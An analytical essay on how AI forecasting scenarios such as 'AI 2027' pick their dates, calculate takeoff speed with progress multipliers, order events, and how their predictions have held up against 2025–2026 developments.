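How early to prepare depends on how the loss from being unprepared compares with the cost of preparing. Suppose a government could have an emergency plan ready by the end of 2027, when the chance that AGI has arrived is 32%. Having the plan by then is worthwhile if the loss from reaching AGI without it would be more than about three times the cost of preparing it (1 ÷ 0.32). If the loss would be 20 times the cost, a 5% chance is enough, and in the example the chance reaches 5% in April 2026, more than a year before the mode. This is a reason to take early dates seriously,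 but not to favor the modal year in particular. A scenario meant to encourage preparation should base its date on how much harm a late response would do, and could reasonably depict a year that its author thinks unlikely.

Early arrival is also the harder case for most plans, because it leaves less time for safety research and for laws to take effect. Lifland tells AXRP that the team tried to write a good ending to *AI 2027* in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months. They couldn't find a version that seemed realistic, mainly because it was hard to see why rival countries would allow a longer slowdown.

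A plan that works if AGI arrives early may still fail if AGI arrives late. For example, companies might accept an emergency halt to training for six months but abandon it after three years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 post, the blogger thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow. He is equally critical of a plan that depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. An author who depicts only early arrival does not test whether a plan would also work if AGI came late.

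One argument for the median is that people may read a scenario's date as a forecast. In *The Good News*, a personal blog post of July 2026, Twyman says that after reading *AI 2027* he took October 2027 as the forecast "watershed moment for mankind". He became less anxious when the authors' forecasts moved beyond 2030. On reading *AI 2040*, he concluded that the date had moved by 13 years, but the 2040 date was the result of a policy the authors recommend. He doesn't allege bad faith. He is only one reader, but the newspapers made a similar mistake despite having professional reasons to check. thezvi, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline rather than only a possibility.

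A modal date is also likely to turn out too early. In the lognormal example, there is a 79% chance that AGI arrives after the modal date, even if the forecaster's probabilities are sound. If AGI takes the median four years and the scenario depicted it after 2.1, the pace ratio for the whole period is 0.53. A well-calibrated author who depicts the mode should therefore expect events to happen later than in the story, and such a delay doesn't by itself show that the forecast was bad. A median date is as likely to turn out too late as too early, so a large miss in either direction is easier to interpret.

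The median solves only part of the problem. In the example, it falls in 2029, a year with only a 12% chance, and readers could mistake "2029" for a confident prediction as easily as "2027". Co-authors may also have very different medians. Hamamoto reports that when the team completed *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and the other authors' ranged from 2031 to 2035. They could agree that 2027 was among the most likely years, but they had no shared median.

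An early date is easier to defend if its probability appears next to the title, along with the milestone and the forecaster's name. The forecaster in the lognormal example could write, "2027 is my most likely year for AGI, at 17%. I think there is a 32% chance that it arrives by the end of that year, and my median is April 2029."

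## How the speed of events inside a scenario is calculated

After dating the first milestone, an author still has to decide how soon the others follow. *AI 2027* calculates each gap by estimating how long human researchers would take without help from AI, then dividing by the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI makes the work go. Readers can dispute the time estimate and the multiplier separately.

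### Work divided by speed

Let G be the work between two milestones, measured in years of research at the ordinary pace, and let m be the progress multiplier. If m stays constant, the step takes G/m years. In most fast scenarios m rises along the way, because better AI helps to build still better AI. Each month on the calendar then counts as m months of work, and the milestone arrives when the total reaches G:

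∫₀ᵀ m(t) dt = G

Here T is the calendar time the step takes. If the multiplier starts at m₀ and doubles every d years, T = d × log₂(1 + G × ln 2 ÷ (m₀ × d)). The table applies this formula to a step that needs six years of work.

| Progress multiplier | Calendar time for six years of work |
|---|---|
| Constant at 1.7 | 3.5 years |
| Starts at 1.2 and doubles every year | 2.2 years |
| Starts at 1.7 and doubles every year | 1.8 years |
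| Starts at 1.7 and doubles every six months | 1.3 years |

Acceleration makes the other inputs matter less. If the multiplier doubles every year, starting it at 1.2 instead of 1.7 adds less than five months, compared with a year and a half if it stays constant. Doubling the work from 6 years to 12 lengthens the step from 3.5 years to 7.1 at a constant 1.7, but only from 1.8 years to 2.6 if the multiplier starts at 1.7 and doubles yearly. An author who is right about acceleration can therefore underestimate the work by half and still be off by less than a year, while one who is wrong about it will be off by much more.

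G and m also have to refer to the same kind of progress. The multiplier in *AI 2027* speeds up only the half of progress that comes from algorithms. If G is measured in years of overall progress, dividing it by a large multiplier makes events happen almost twice as fast as intended.

### Ninety-five years of work in two months

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, applies the method to the steps after the superhuman coder. It assumes that milestone arrives in March 2027 and holds training compute fixed, so all further progress has to come from better software.

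| Step | Work at the human pace (median) | Progress multiplier, start to end | Simulated time (median) | Time in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years | 3 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 1 month |

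The multiplier rises exponentially over each step. If it depends on the share of the work completed, a step that starts at multiplier a and ends at b takes G × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a) years. For the last step, that is 95 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) ÷ ln 8, or about two months, which matches the simulation.

Each step needs about five times as much work as the one before, but the average speed rises by a larger factor, so each step takes less time. If the multiplier had stopped at 250, the last step would have taken about four and a half months, longer than the step before it.

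Similar arithmetic helps explain why the chapters of *AI 2027* go from covering four months to covering one. In early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as normal, which makes overall progress about 1.25 times as fast, so a four-month chapter contains five months of ordinary progress. In June 2027 overall progress is about five times as fast as normal, so a one-month chapter also contains about five months of ordinary progress. By November algorithms improve 250 times as fast as normal. A month would then contain about ten years of ordinary progress, and a monthly chapter has to leave most of it out.

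The three median times add up to about nine months, which is how long takeoff lasts in the story. The simulated median for the whole takeoff is longer, about a year, because a long delay at any one step can outweigh quick progress at the others. That median would put superintelligence in April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100.

### Where the estimates come from

For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked what a superhuman coder might still lack. If the coder only needs new training environments, people might build them in about two years. If those environments take much more computing power, or if the missing skill requires a scientific discovery, they guess about five years. The four-year estimate in the table combines these cases, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years.

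The next step uses a rule for diminishing returns. Suppose the field has done ten years' worth of research when AI matches the median researcher at a leading company, and needs five more to match the best. The total grows by half, from 10 to 15. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the jump to a superintelligent researcher as twice as large, so the total has to grow by half two more times, from 15 to 33.75, which takes about 19 more years of research. If the five years were ten, the same rule would give 60. Errors in the early estimate grow with each step, and the 80% range for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

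The multipliers also depend heavily on judgement. A superhuman coder might write research code 100 times as fast as people do, but the supplement estimates that it would speed up research only fivefold, because researchers would still wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Most of the gain would come from using the same chips better. A company could temporarily give all its chips to its most promising project, which might make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. It could also run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they waste a run, and test more variables at once. Identical copies of one AI might share blind spots, which would reduce the speed by up to a fifth. Together these estimates give a multiplier of 5.8, but the supplement uses 5.

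A similar breakdown for the superhuman AI researcher gave a multiplier of 417, which seemed too high to Kokotajlo and Lifland. They preferred two estimates based on surveys, 26 and 24, and settled on 25. The surveys were tiny. One asked six AI safety researchers how they would manage with less computing power, another asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much better the best researchers are, and a third, by other researchers, questioned five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The supplement also contains a calculation error. Its formula for working with a thirtieth of the computing power gives 26% of the normal pace, not 22%, though correcting this would barely change the multiplier. A bigger worry is that much the same method gave a believable answer for coders and an unbelievable one for researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this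 as a reason to think that 5 may be too high for coders.

### Why faster employees speed up progress by less

A company whose staff write code twice as fast makes progress less than twice as fast. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time. Doubling its speed cuts the total time by a quarter, so the researcher works 1.33 times as fast. The company has the same number of chips, so there is less computing power for each hour's worth of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a tenfold cut in computing power reduces research to 40% of its normal pace. By the same rule, the company's algorithms improve only 1.19 times as fast. Better algorithms supply half of overall progress. Growth in computing power supplies the other half and doesn't speed up, so overall progress is about 1.09 times as fast as before.

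Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits this kind of gain. If half the work can't go any faster, then making the other half infinitely fast only doubles the overall pace. Critics used this argument to predict low multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the mix of tasks isn't fixed. An AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research even if each experiment took as long as before. This is a good reply for an AI with excellent research judgement, but for one that only codes well, it depends on whether companies can use plentiful code to make up for scarce computing power.

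### Dating the first milestone

The takeoff calculation starts when the superhuman coder arrives. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), another supplement to *AI 2027*, estimates that date. Its simpler model starts from a METR task horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland set the horizon that a superhuman coder would need at ten years, and Jurkovic set it at six weeks. Both gave similar weight to a steady doubling time and to one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling.

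The shape of the curve makes a large difference. With 2,000 working hours to a year, a time horizon has to double about 16 times to grow from 15 minutes to ten years. This takes six years if every doubling takes 4.5 months, but three if the first takes 4.5 months and each one after that is 10% shorter than the last. Help from AI would shorten both figures.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objects that the shrinking version reaches infinity on a date that has nothing to do with how capable AI is at the start. If the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.6 and so on, even an endless series of them adds up to only 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1). Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would add more than 13 years to a steady trend, but less than eight months to this one. A Reddit user who tried it in the authors' simulation found that the most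 likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

titotal, a computational physicist, also ran the model's formula for AI's help with research backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. titotal then drew six curves that could each claim to fit METR's data if their author had a plausible reason to ignore some of the points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of the curves, and used them to show how little the data could rule out.

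Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, including a widely shared graph that did not represent the model. They dropped one of their arguments for a shrinking doubling time but still defended the assumption, arguing that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They also argued that no model could include every important influence and test each one against data, so a forecaster had to use judgement. They still thought a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility.

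*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but finds that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. That is fair, since a trend can change for reasons that past data don't show. But if the data don't show which curve is right, the forecaster's choice of curve largely determines the date, and the simulation mostly calculates the consequences of that choice. A May 2025 revision moved Lifland's own forecast dates two years later, from 2027 to 2029 in one model and from 2028 to 2030 in the other.

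Lifland and Jurkovic report that a bug, later corrected, had made the model's median date about nine months too early. AI was supposed to make algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway there, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the program made it 3.06 because it applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier instead of only the part above 1.

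### FutureSearch's longer estimate

The supplements also include estimates commissioned from FutureSearch, a company that employs professional forecasters. Its three forecasters expected the superhuman coder to arrive in 2032 using the more complex model, and in 2033 when they also allowed for factors outside the model. Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

The more complex model starts from the point when AI matches the best humans on METR's RE-Bench test and adds up the work needed to get from there to a superhuman coder. The table gives median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace, before any speed-up from AI.

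| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Linked projects and a company's own specialities | 3.1 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Working fast and cheaply enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
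| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch expected the first of the three gaps, which METR's trend measures most directly, to take the least time. FutureSearch's date is later because of everything else, especially work without clear instructions or automatic tests. Even if METR's trend continues exactly as Lifland expected, that would not by itself settle this disagreement.

FutureSearch expected a slower takeoff too. Kokotajlo and Lifland report its median as 0.55 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, and one year from that to a superintelligent researcher. Their own figures were 0.3 years for each step. FutureSearch thought the second step would take people only 11.5 years without AI, while Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated 19. If 11.5 years of work takes one year, AI speeds it up about 11 times on average, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply about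 64 times. Three people's medians are too few to give a precise ratio, but FutureSearch clearly expected AI to help much less.

### The AI Futures Model and its anchors

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these separate forecasts with one simulation. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the period from the present to superintelligence, and its first milestone is the automated coder. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The forecaster sets how much effective compute an automated coder requires, and the simulation calculates when a leading company will reach that level.

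The original version set the requirement by extending the trend in METR task horizons to the length the forecaster thought an automated coder would need. The simulation accounts for slower growth in chips, investment and staff, which delays the date, and for AI's help with research, which brings it forward. It also allows doublings to get easier as tasks get longer, so titotal's question about the shape of the curve remains. Kokotajlo's forecast for the automated coder moved back five years, to 2034, when the trend was held steady and his other inputs were unchanged. The forecast was 2030 when the steady trend used METR's faster recent doubling time of about four months.

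METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the parameter controlling this shape could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note offers a model with 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. A simpler model is easier to check but leaves out things that might matter, and the 2032 date is a forecast, as are the competing dates.

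By August 2026 the team had two more ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer the one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's software engineers work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time and 20 for the automated coder, with the uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. That difference has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

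The estimated date is less sensitive to the threshold than to the current uplift. If an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 32, the date moves only to September 2028. If the current uplift is 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a study, the date moves to May 2029. Lifland and colleagues note that METR thought its result was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant bias would not by itself produce such rapid growth.

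The third anchor is revenue. The forecaster guesses what the leading AI company's annual revenue will be when it first has an automated coder, and extends the relationship between capability and revenue to that point. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers.

All three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would provide, because the same people guessed the thresholds and all three anchors feed into the same simulation. The forecasters' overall estimates also differ far more than the anchors' dates. Their medians for the automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, assuming that only technical limits hold companies back.

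### Limits from compute and experiments

With Lifland's median inputs, the December 2025 model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the simpler *AI 2027* model did when it used a shrinking doubling time. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before that milestone, partly because the old model did not account for discoveries getting harder to find. About one year came from recognising that research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, and another from expecting slower growth in chips and staff. Changes to other inputs, mostly those that control how METR task horizons grow, added the rest. AI Futures Project says these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

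Critics disputed the role of experiments from the start. The argument depends on r, the number of times the value of AI's research labour doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress can accelerate without more chips if r is above 1, because AI then improves faster than research gets harder; below 1, the acceleration dies out. *Takeoff Forecast* gives step estimates that imply an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, a researcher whose earlier work the supplement draws on, estimated 2 in 2022 and later lowered that to 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI thought r was probably near or below 1 once they allowed for experiments and data, so that software alone would yield less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

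Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that Davidson mainly measured how much less compute new algorithms need to do what old ones could already do. Some new methods also reach abilities that the old ones never would. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the old methods to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best computer programs. This is a reason to expect a higher r, but it does not show that r is 4.

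The team's newer model is closer to its critics' view. In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, if only AI's judgement about research improves, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months at a ratio of 0.7 and about 13 years at 1.2. Takeoffs in the new model are faster than the 13-year figure suggests, because the model also includes growth in computing power and better coding. In 38% of the new model's runs, the doublings still get shorter.

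A company also has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. If a training run takes two months, training six generations in a row takes a year, however quickly researchers find better algorithms. The August 2026 version accounts for training time, which Lifland and colleagues say makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### When adoption sets the pace

AI may take a long time to change the world even if it improves quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. Sceptics who think both kinds of limit are important expect a takeoff lasting decades, in which AI automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and then uses the extra chips to improve a little further.

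Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a rival account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them across the economy as separate stages. Adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a hospital with a promising diagnostic system still has to test it on its own patients, settle who is liable for errors and retrain its staff.

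If they are right, the progress multiplier applies to the wrong part of the calculation. Suppose a technology needs six years of research at the ordinary pace and another 15 years to spread. A multiplier of 10 cuts the research to about seven months, but the total falls only from 21 years to 15.6, and even instant research could not bring it below 15.

Supporters of a fast takeoff can reply that AI research is unusually easy to automate. The company that builds a coding AI is its first user and doesn't need a regulator's permission to use it on its own software. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that rapid progress inside a company would carry over easily to the outside world. A chess program can improve by playing against itself, but many other skills require experience that comes only from using a system in real conditions, and cost and safety limit how quickly people can gather it.

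Erdil and Barnett also argue that most of AI's value should come from wide use, not automated research, because research and development accounts for only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. In their supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that this may eventually be true, but expect automated research to produce enormous new capabilities first. The 20% figure describes past economies, in which people did the research, so it can't establish what happens when AI does it. It is better evidence about how soon the effects would reach the rest of the economy. If takeoff lasts nine months inside OpenBrain and hospitals need ten years to adopt the results, an author has to plot the company's story in months and the hospitals' in years.

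## How events are put in order and how well the order has held

A scenario writer whose AI companies move in months and whose governments move in years still has to decide how to order events between the two. A licensing law that takes two years to pass could come before or after the breakthrough it covers, and much of the later plot depends on that order.

### Writing forwards

*AI 2027* builds its order of events one period at a time. At the end of each period, its writers asked "what would happen next" and worked out what each actor would do, given who had which models, how many chips they owned, how good their security was and what each government knew. The result became the starting point for the next period.

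The theft of Agent-2 shows how this works. By early 2026 in the story, stealing Agent-1 could speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. In mid-2026 China has too few chips and weaker models than OpenBrain, but it has spies inside the company. Its cyber experts think they can steal a model, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders can take Agent-1 immediately, or wait for a better model and risk losing their chance. They wait, and take Agent-2 in February 2027. Stealing Agent-1 in 2026 would have given them a weaker model, and OpenBrain would probably have improved its security before Agent-2 existed.

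Earlier chapters also limit what can happen in later ones. The American president answers the theft with cyberattacks on China's leading AI project, but they do little immediate damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a site with no outside connections. If China had built that site after the theft, the cyberattacks might have worked.

An author writing the events of 2027 may find that they depend on something missing from 2026, such as that site. This is a good reason to discard a draft and start again, as the authors did many times. Redrafting catches contradictions, but it doesn't guarantee a fresh view of what might happen. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says many features of his first draft, from early 2024, lasted until publication, although much else changed.

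### Working backwards

In backcasting, the author fixes an end state, asks what must have happened just before it, and works backward in this way to the present. Energy planners developed the method around 1980 to study futures that people might want to bring about.

Suppose a government wants inspectors to be able to verify, by the end of 2032, that no company is training a model above an agreed size. The inspectors will need training, and before that a legal right to enter data centres. The government has to know where the large data centres are before it can draft a workable law. If a register of data centres takes one year, the law two years and the inspectors' training one year, work on the register has to begin by the end of 2028.

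Working backwards from an ending gives an order and a latest starting date for each step, which is useful for planning, but it doesn't show that anybody would take those steps. Kokotajlo complained in 2021 that people writing about AI worked backwards from endings they had already chosen, which is a serious fault in a prediction.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* combines the two methods. It was written forwards from October 2027, but towards an outcome chosen in advance. Lifland agrees on AXRP that humanity gets luckier in several places than it should. An author who chooses the ending first often has to rely on luck where events would ordinarily lead somewhere else.

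### Scoring how events affect each other

Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s, makes judgements about order explicit. The author lists the events, gives each a starting probability, and estimates how much each event would raise or lower the odds of the others.

This example uses invented numbers and three events: a damaging cyberattack by AI, the theft of a leading company's model, and a law that requires a licence for large training runs. Suppose an attack makes licensing six times as likely in any month, because voters demand action. A theft doubles the chance of an attack and triples the chance of licensing. Licensing halves the chance of the other two, because licence holders have to improve their security.

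| What has happened so far | Monthly chance of an attack | Monthly chance of a theft | Monthly chance of licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Attack | – | 2% | 6% |
| Theft | 8% | – | 3% |
| Licensing | 2% | 1% | – |

The chance that a particular event comes next is roughly its monthly chance divided by the total for the row. At the start, an attack has a 4/7 (57%) chance of coming first. After an attack, licensing has a 6/8 (75%) chance of coming before a theft. The chance of an attack, then licensing, then a theft is therefore 0.57 × 0.75, or 43%. The next table gives the chance of each of the six possible orders, assuming that all three events eventually happen and that no two happen in the same month.

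| Order | If events don't affect each other | With the effects above |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, theft, licensing | 38% | 14% |
| Attack, licensing, theft | 19% | 43% |
| Theft, attack, licensing | 23% | 21% |
| Theft, licensing, attack | 6% | 8% |
| Licensing, attack, theft | 10% | 10% |
| Licensing, theft, attack | 5% | 5% |

Ranking the events by their starting chances alone would put theft before licensing. Once the effects are included, licensing comes before theft in 57% of cases, up from 33%. Even so, the most likely order of all the events has less than a 50% chance.

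The result depends heavily on the guess about how much an attack raises the chance of licensing. If an attack only doubled that chance, theft and licensing would be equally likely to come next. The method is probably most useful for finding guesses like this, because the author then knows what to research. The number of guesses also grows quickly, from 6 for three events to 90 for ten. Because the scores cover one pair of events at a time, they miss effects that need a combination, such as a law that passes only after both an attack and a theft. Writing forwards involves similar judgements, but the author makes them one by one and seldom records the alternatives.

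### Fixed orders and guesses

Some events can only happen in one order. For example, a model must exist before anyone can steal it. Other orders rest on an argument that could be wrong, or on little more than a hunch. The table sorts five pairs of events from *AI 2027* this way.

| Earlier event | Later event | What supports the order |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain trains Agent-2 | China steals Agent-2 | Logic: the thief needs something to steal |
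| OpenBrain trains Agent-3 | OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini | Logic: Agent-3-mini is a smaller model made from Agent-3 |
| AI automates coding | AI matches the best researchers' judgement | An argument: automated coders can quickly build the training tasks that teach judgement |
| China steals Agent-2 | The White House sends military staff to guard OpenBrain | A guess about officials, who could also act on a warning |
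| Hacking by AI alarms governments | AI's help with bioweapons alarms governments | A guess about technology and criminals |

Whether AI masters hacking or bioweapons first matters for policy. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects hacking to frighten people first because AI is improving especially quickly at coding, hackers need no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. If he is right, governments will have to confront the security of AI when it masters hacking, and some regulation may already be in place when it masters bioweapons. He thinks this would be good for biosafety but bad for people who publish open models, which governments would restrict, and for people who want to pause AI, since no government would want to fall behind a rival's automated hackers.

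In the scenario itself, the two abilities appear together in Agent-1, which by late 2025 is "a good hacker" and could give terrorists substantial help with bioweapons. The officials who see Agent-2 in February 2027 are most interested in its hacking, while the bioweapon danger becomes prominent in July, when outside testers examine Agent-3-mini.

Real companies took formal precautions in the other order, over biological weapons first and hacking second. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment from February, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to higher safety levels over biological weapons while it was still unclear how well AI systems could hack without human help. Two months later, Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability. Alexander's guess therefore looks better as a forecast of public alarm than of companies'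 precautions. However, his hopeful conclusion depends both on that alarm and on governments making rules before AI can give terrorists serious help.

### Branches

An author can follow more than one outcome by branching, which means writing the story twice from an event that could go either way. A good place to branch is a decision that somebody could realistically make differently and that changes what follows, such as the committee's vote in October 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the team gave *AI 2027* a second ending to show which decisions separate a good outcome from a bad one, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

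A branch in a scenario covers only uncertainty about what happens after it. The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event up to October 2027, when a committee makes the decision that separates them. That decision is hard because China is only months behind, and China is that close because it stole Agent-2. If the theft never happens, both endings lose an important premise.

Branching earlier would cover more possibilities, but each two-way fork doubles the number of endings to write. Forks at the theft and the vote would give four endings, and ten forks would give 1,024. Authors have to leave most forks out, and readers can't easily tell which ones are missing.

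### What detail costs

A chain of ten steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of holding. Much of the loss comes early, as the chance falls to 51% after three steps and 33% after five. If each step is 90% likely, the whole chain has a 35% chance. One improbable detail can lower the probability as much as all ten steps together. Lifland recalls that the authors gave a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals they assigned to their AI systems. Adding a detail that unlikely to the chain of 80% steps would cut its chance to between 1% and 2%.

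A scenario can therefore be almost certain to get at least one step wrong and still get most of them right. If the ten steps did not depend on each other, eight would happen on average. But if each step makes the next one possible, a failure at step three could prevent the seven after it.

Errors in timing also add up. Ten events have nine gaps between them. Suppose the author typically misjudges each gap by three months, in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the date of the tenth event is 3 × √9, or nine months. But if one cause, such as a chip shortage, lengthens every gap by three months, the errors don't cancel and the tenth event comes 27 months late. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the typical error in that date is about 20 months.

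A shared delay throws off a scenario's dates more than separate delays do, but it is less likely to change the order of events because it moves them all in the same direction. Suppose a scenario puts a major cyberattack in March and a licensing law in June. If the errors in the two dates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months, there is about a 24% chance that the law comes first. If the same cause delays both events by the same amount, their order stays the same.

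On this reasoning, events inside one company should keep their order better than events that depend partly on engineers and partly on politicians. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had one pair of the second kind, with American chip export controls in mid-2024 and AI's success at Diplomacy in 2025. As *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledges, both happened in late 2022. They came in the order he had given, but only about six weeks apart, so the correct order was probably luck. The scenario also included a rise in AI propaganda that did not appear, and changing the dates would not fix that error.

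### The lead between companies

*AI 2027* places OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it. In its February 2026 assessment, AI Futures Project put the real lead between the top American companies at zero to two months.

If OpenBrain's lead were two months instead of about six, the order of several later events could change. In the story, the trailing companies reach roughly the level of OpenBrain's January 2027 system in July. They see that they can't compete, so they lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain, but by then it has the president's support. With the shorter lead, they would have reached that level in March and might have preferred to keep racing. The committee's vote in October would also matter less if two other companies were about to build their own Agent-4.

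A short lead could still matter during a fast takeoff. Agent-4 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as normal, so two months bring more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress. A company two months behind could then have much less capable AI, at least until it had its own Agent-4.

It is also hard to tell which company leads. A reader commenting on the assessment objected that companies had specialised and were ahead in different areas, and that the assessment hadn't said which company was in front. Two months later, Anthropic's Logan Graham estimated that competitors might need six to eighteen months to match his company's new model at hacking. That is closer to the scenario's gap than to the assessment's, but it covers only hacking and comes from an employee of the company in the lead.

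### What companies keep to themselves

In *AI 2027*, the gap between internal and public models widens as AI research speeds up. OpenBrain finishes Agent-1 in late 2025 and releases it in early 2026. It withholds Agent-2 in January 2027. It has Agent-3 by March but releases only a smaller version to the public, in July. Only about 200 employees and 50 officials, along with some Chinese spies, know Agent-2's full abilities.

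The reader who questioned OpenBrain's lead had expected companies to keep a model like Agent-1 private for at least four months, but evidence from early 2026 suggested to them that customers were getting the best coding models after about one. The reader inferred this partly from the ten weeks between two Anthropic releases and admitted to speculating.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who contributed to the original timelines research, describes how the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to about 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could strengthen their defences.

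FutureSearch compares Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos to OpenBrain's decision to withhold Agent-2. If the comparison holds, the event came nine months early. The comparison works well for a company deciding that a model is too dangerous to release, but poorly for secrecy, because Anthropic published its findings and gave the model to competitors. OpenBrain's real motive, to concentrate on its own research, also differs from the reason Anthropic gave. If the secrecy is what prevents the public from reacting in the story, the real event lacked the part that matters most to the plot.

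### A tracker of 53 predictions

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) is the most systematic check of individual claims. It is an independent project by someone who works on AI transformation in Hamburg. The author extracted 53 predictions from the scenario and gave each a page with the original claim, evidence for and against, and a note on what would change its status. AI agents collect new evidence every week, and the author approves each change of status. In April 2026 the author rated 14 predictions as confirmed, three as ahead, ten as on track, 13 as "emerging" and four as behind. It was too early to test the other nine.

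The scenario's apparent accuracy depends on which predictions are included. The author counts 27 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, which is 51% of the total. The share rises to 61% if the predictions that nobody can test yet are left out, and to 87% if the "emerging" ones are also left out.

The author's main finding is that most capability predictions are late while those about safety, security and government are on time or early, so risks are "arriving before the raw capabilities that were supposed to produce them". One late prediction was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025. The best actual score by then was 74.5%. The prominent early case was Mythos, which the author matches to Agent-2 and counts as about a year ahead of the prediction.

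The published totals give this pattern limited support. Only three predictions are marked "ahead" and four "behind", and the totals don't separate capabilities from risks. The tracker's author has since conceded that some capability predictions look roughly on time. The narrower claim is that evidence remains mixed on whether gains in benchmark scores lead to reliable work on long tasks, and then to much faster AI research.

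Hacking ability came early with Mythos, while other capabilities that the scenario expected by the same time had not arrived. The risk also didn't arrive before the ability that causes it, because Mythos could already find thousands of unknown flaws. The scenario still got the order wrong, and a government that waited for AI to automate research before it worried about AI hacking would have waited too long.

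### When a match is a judgement

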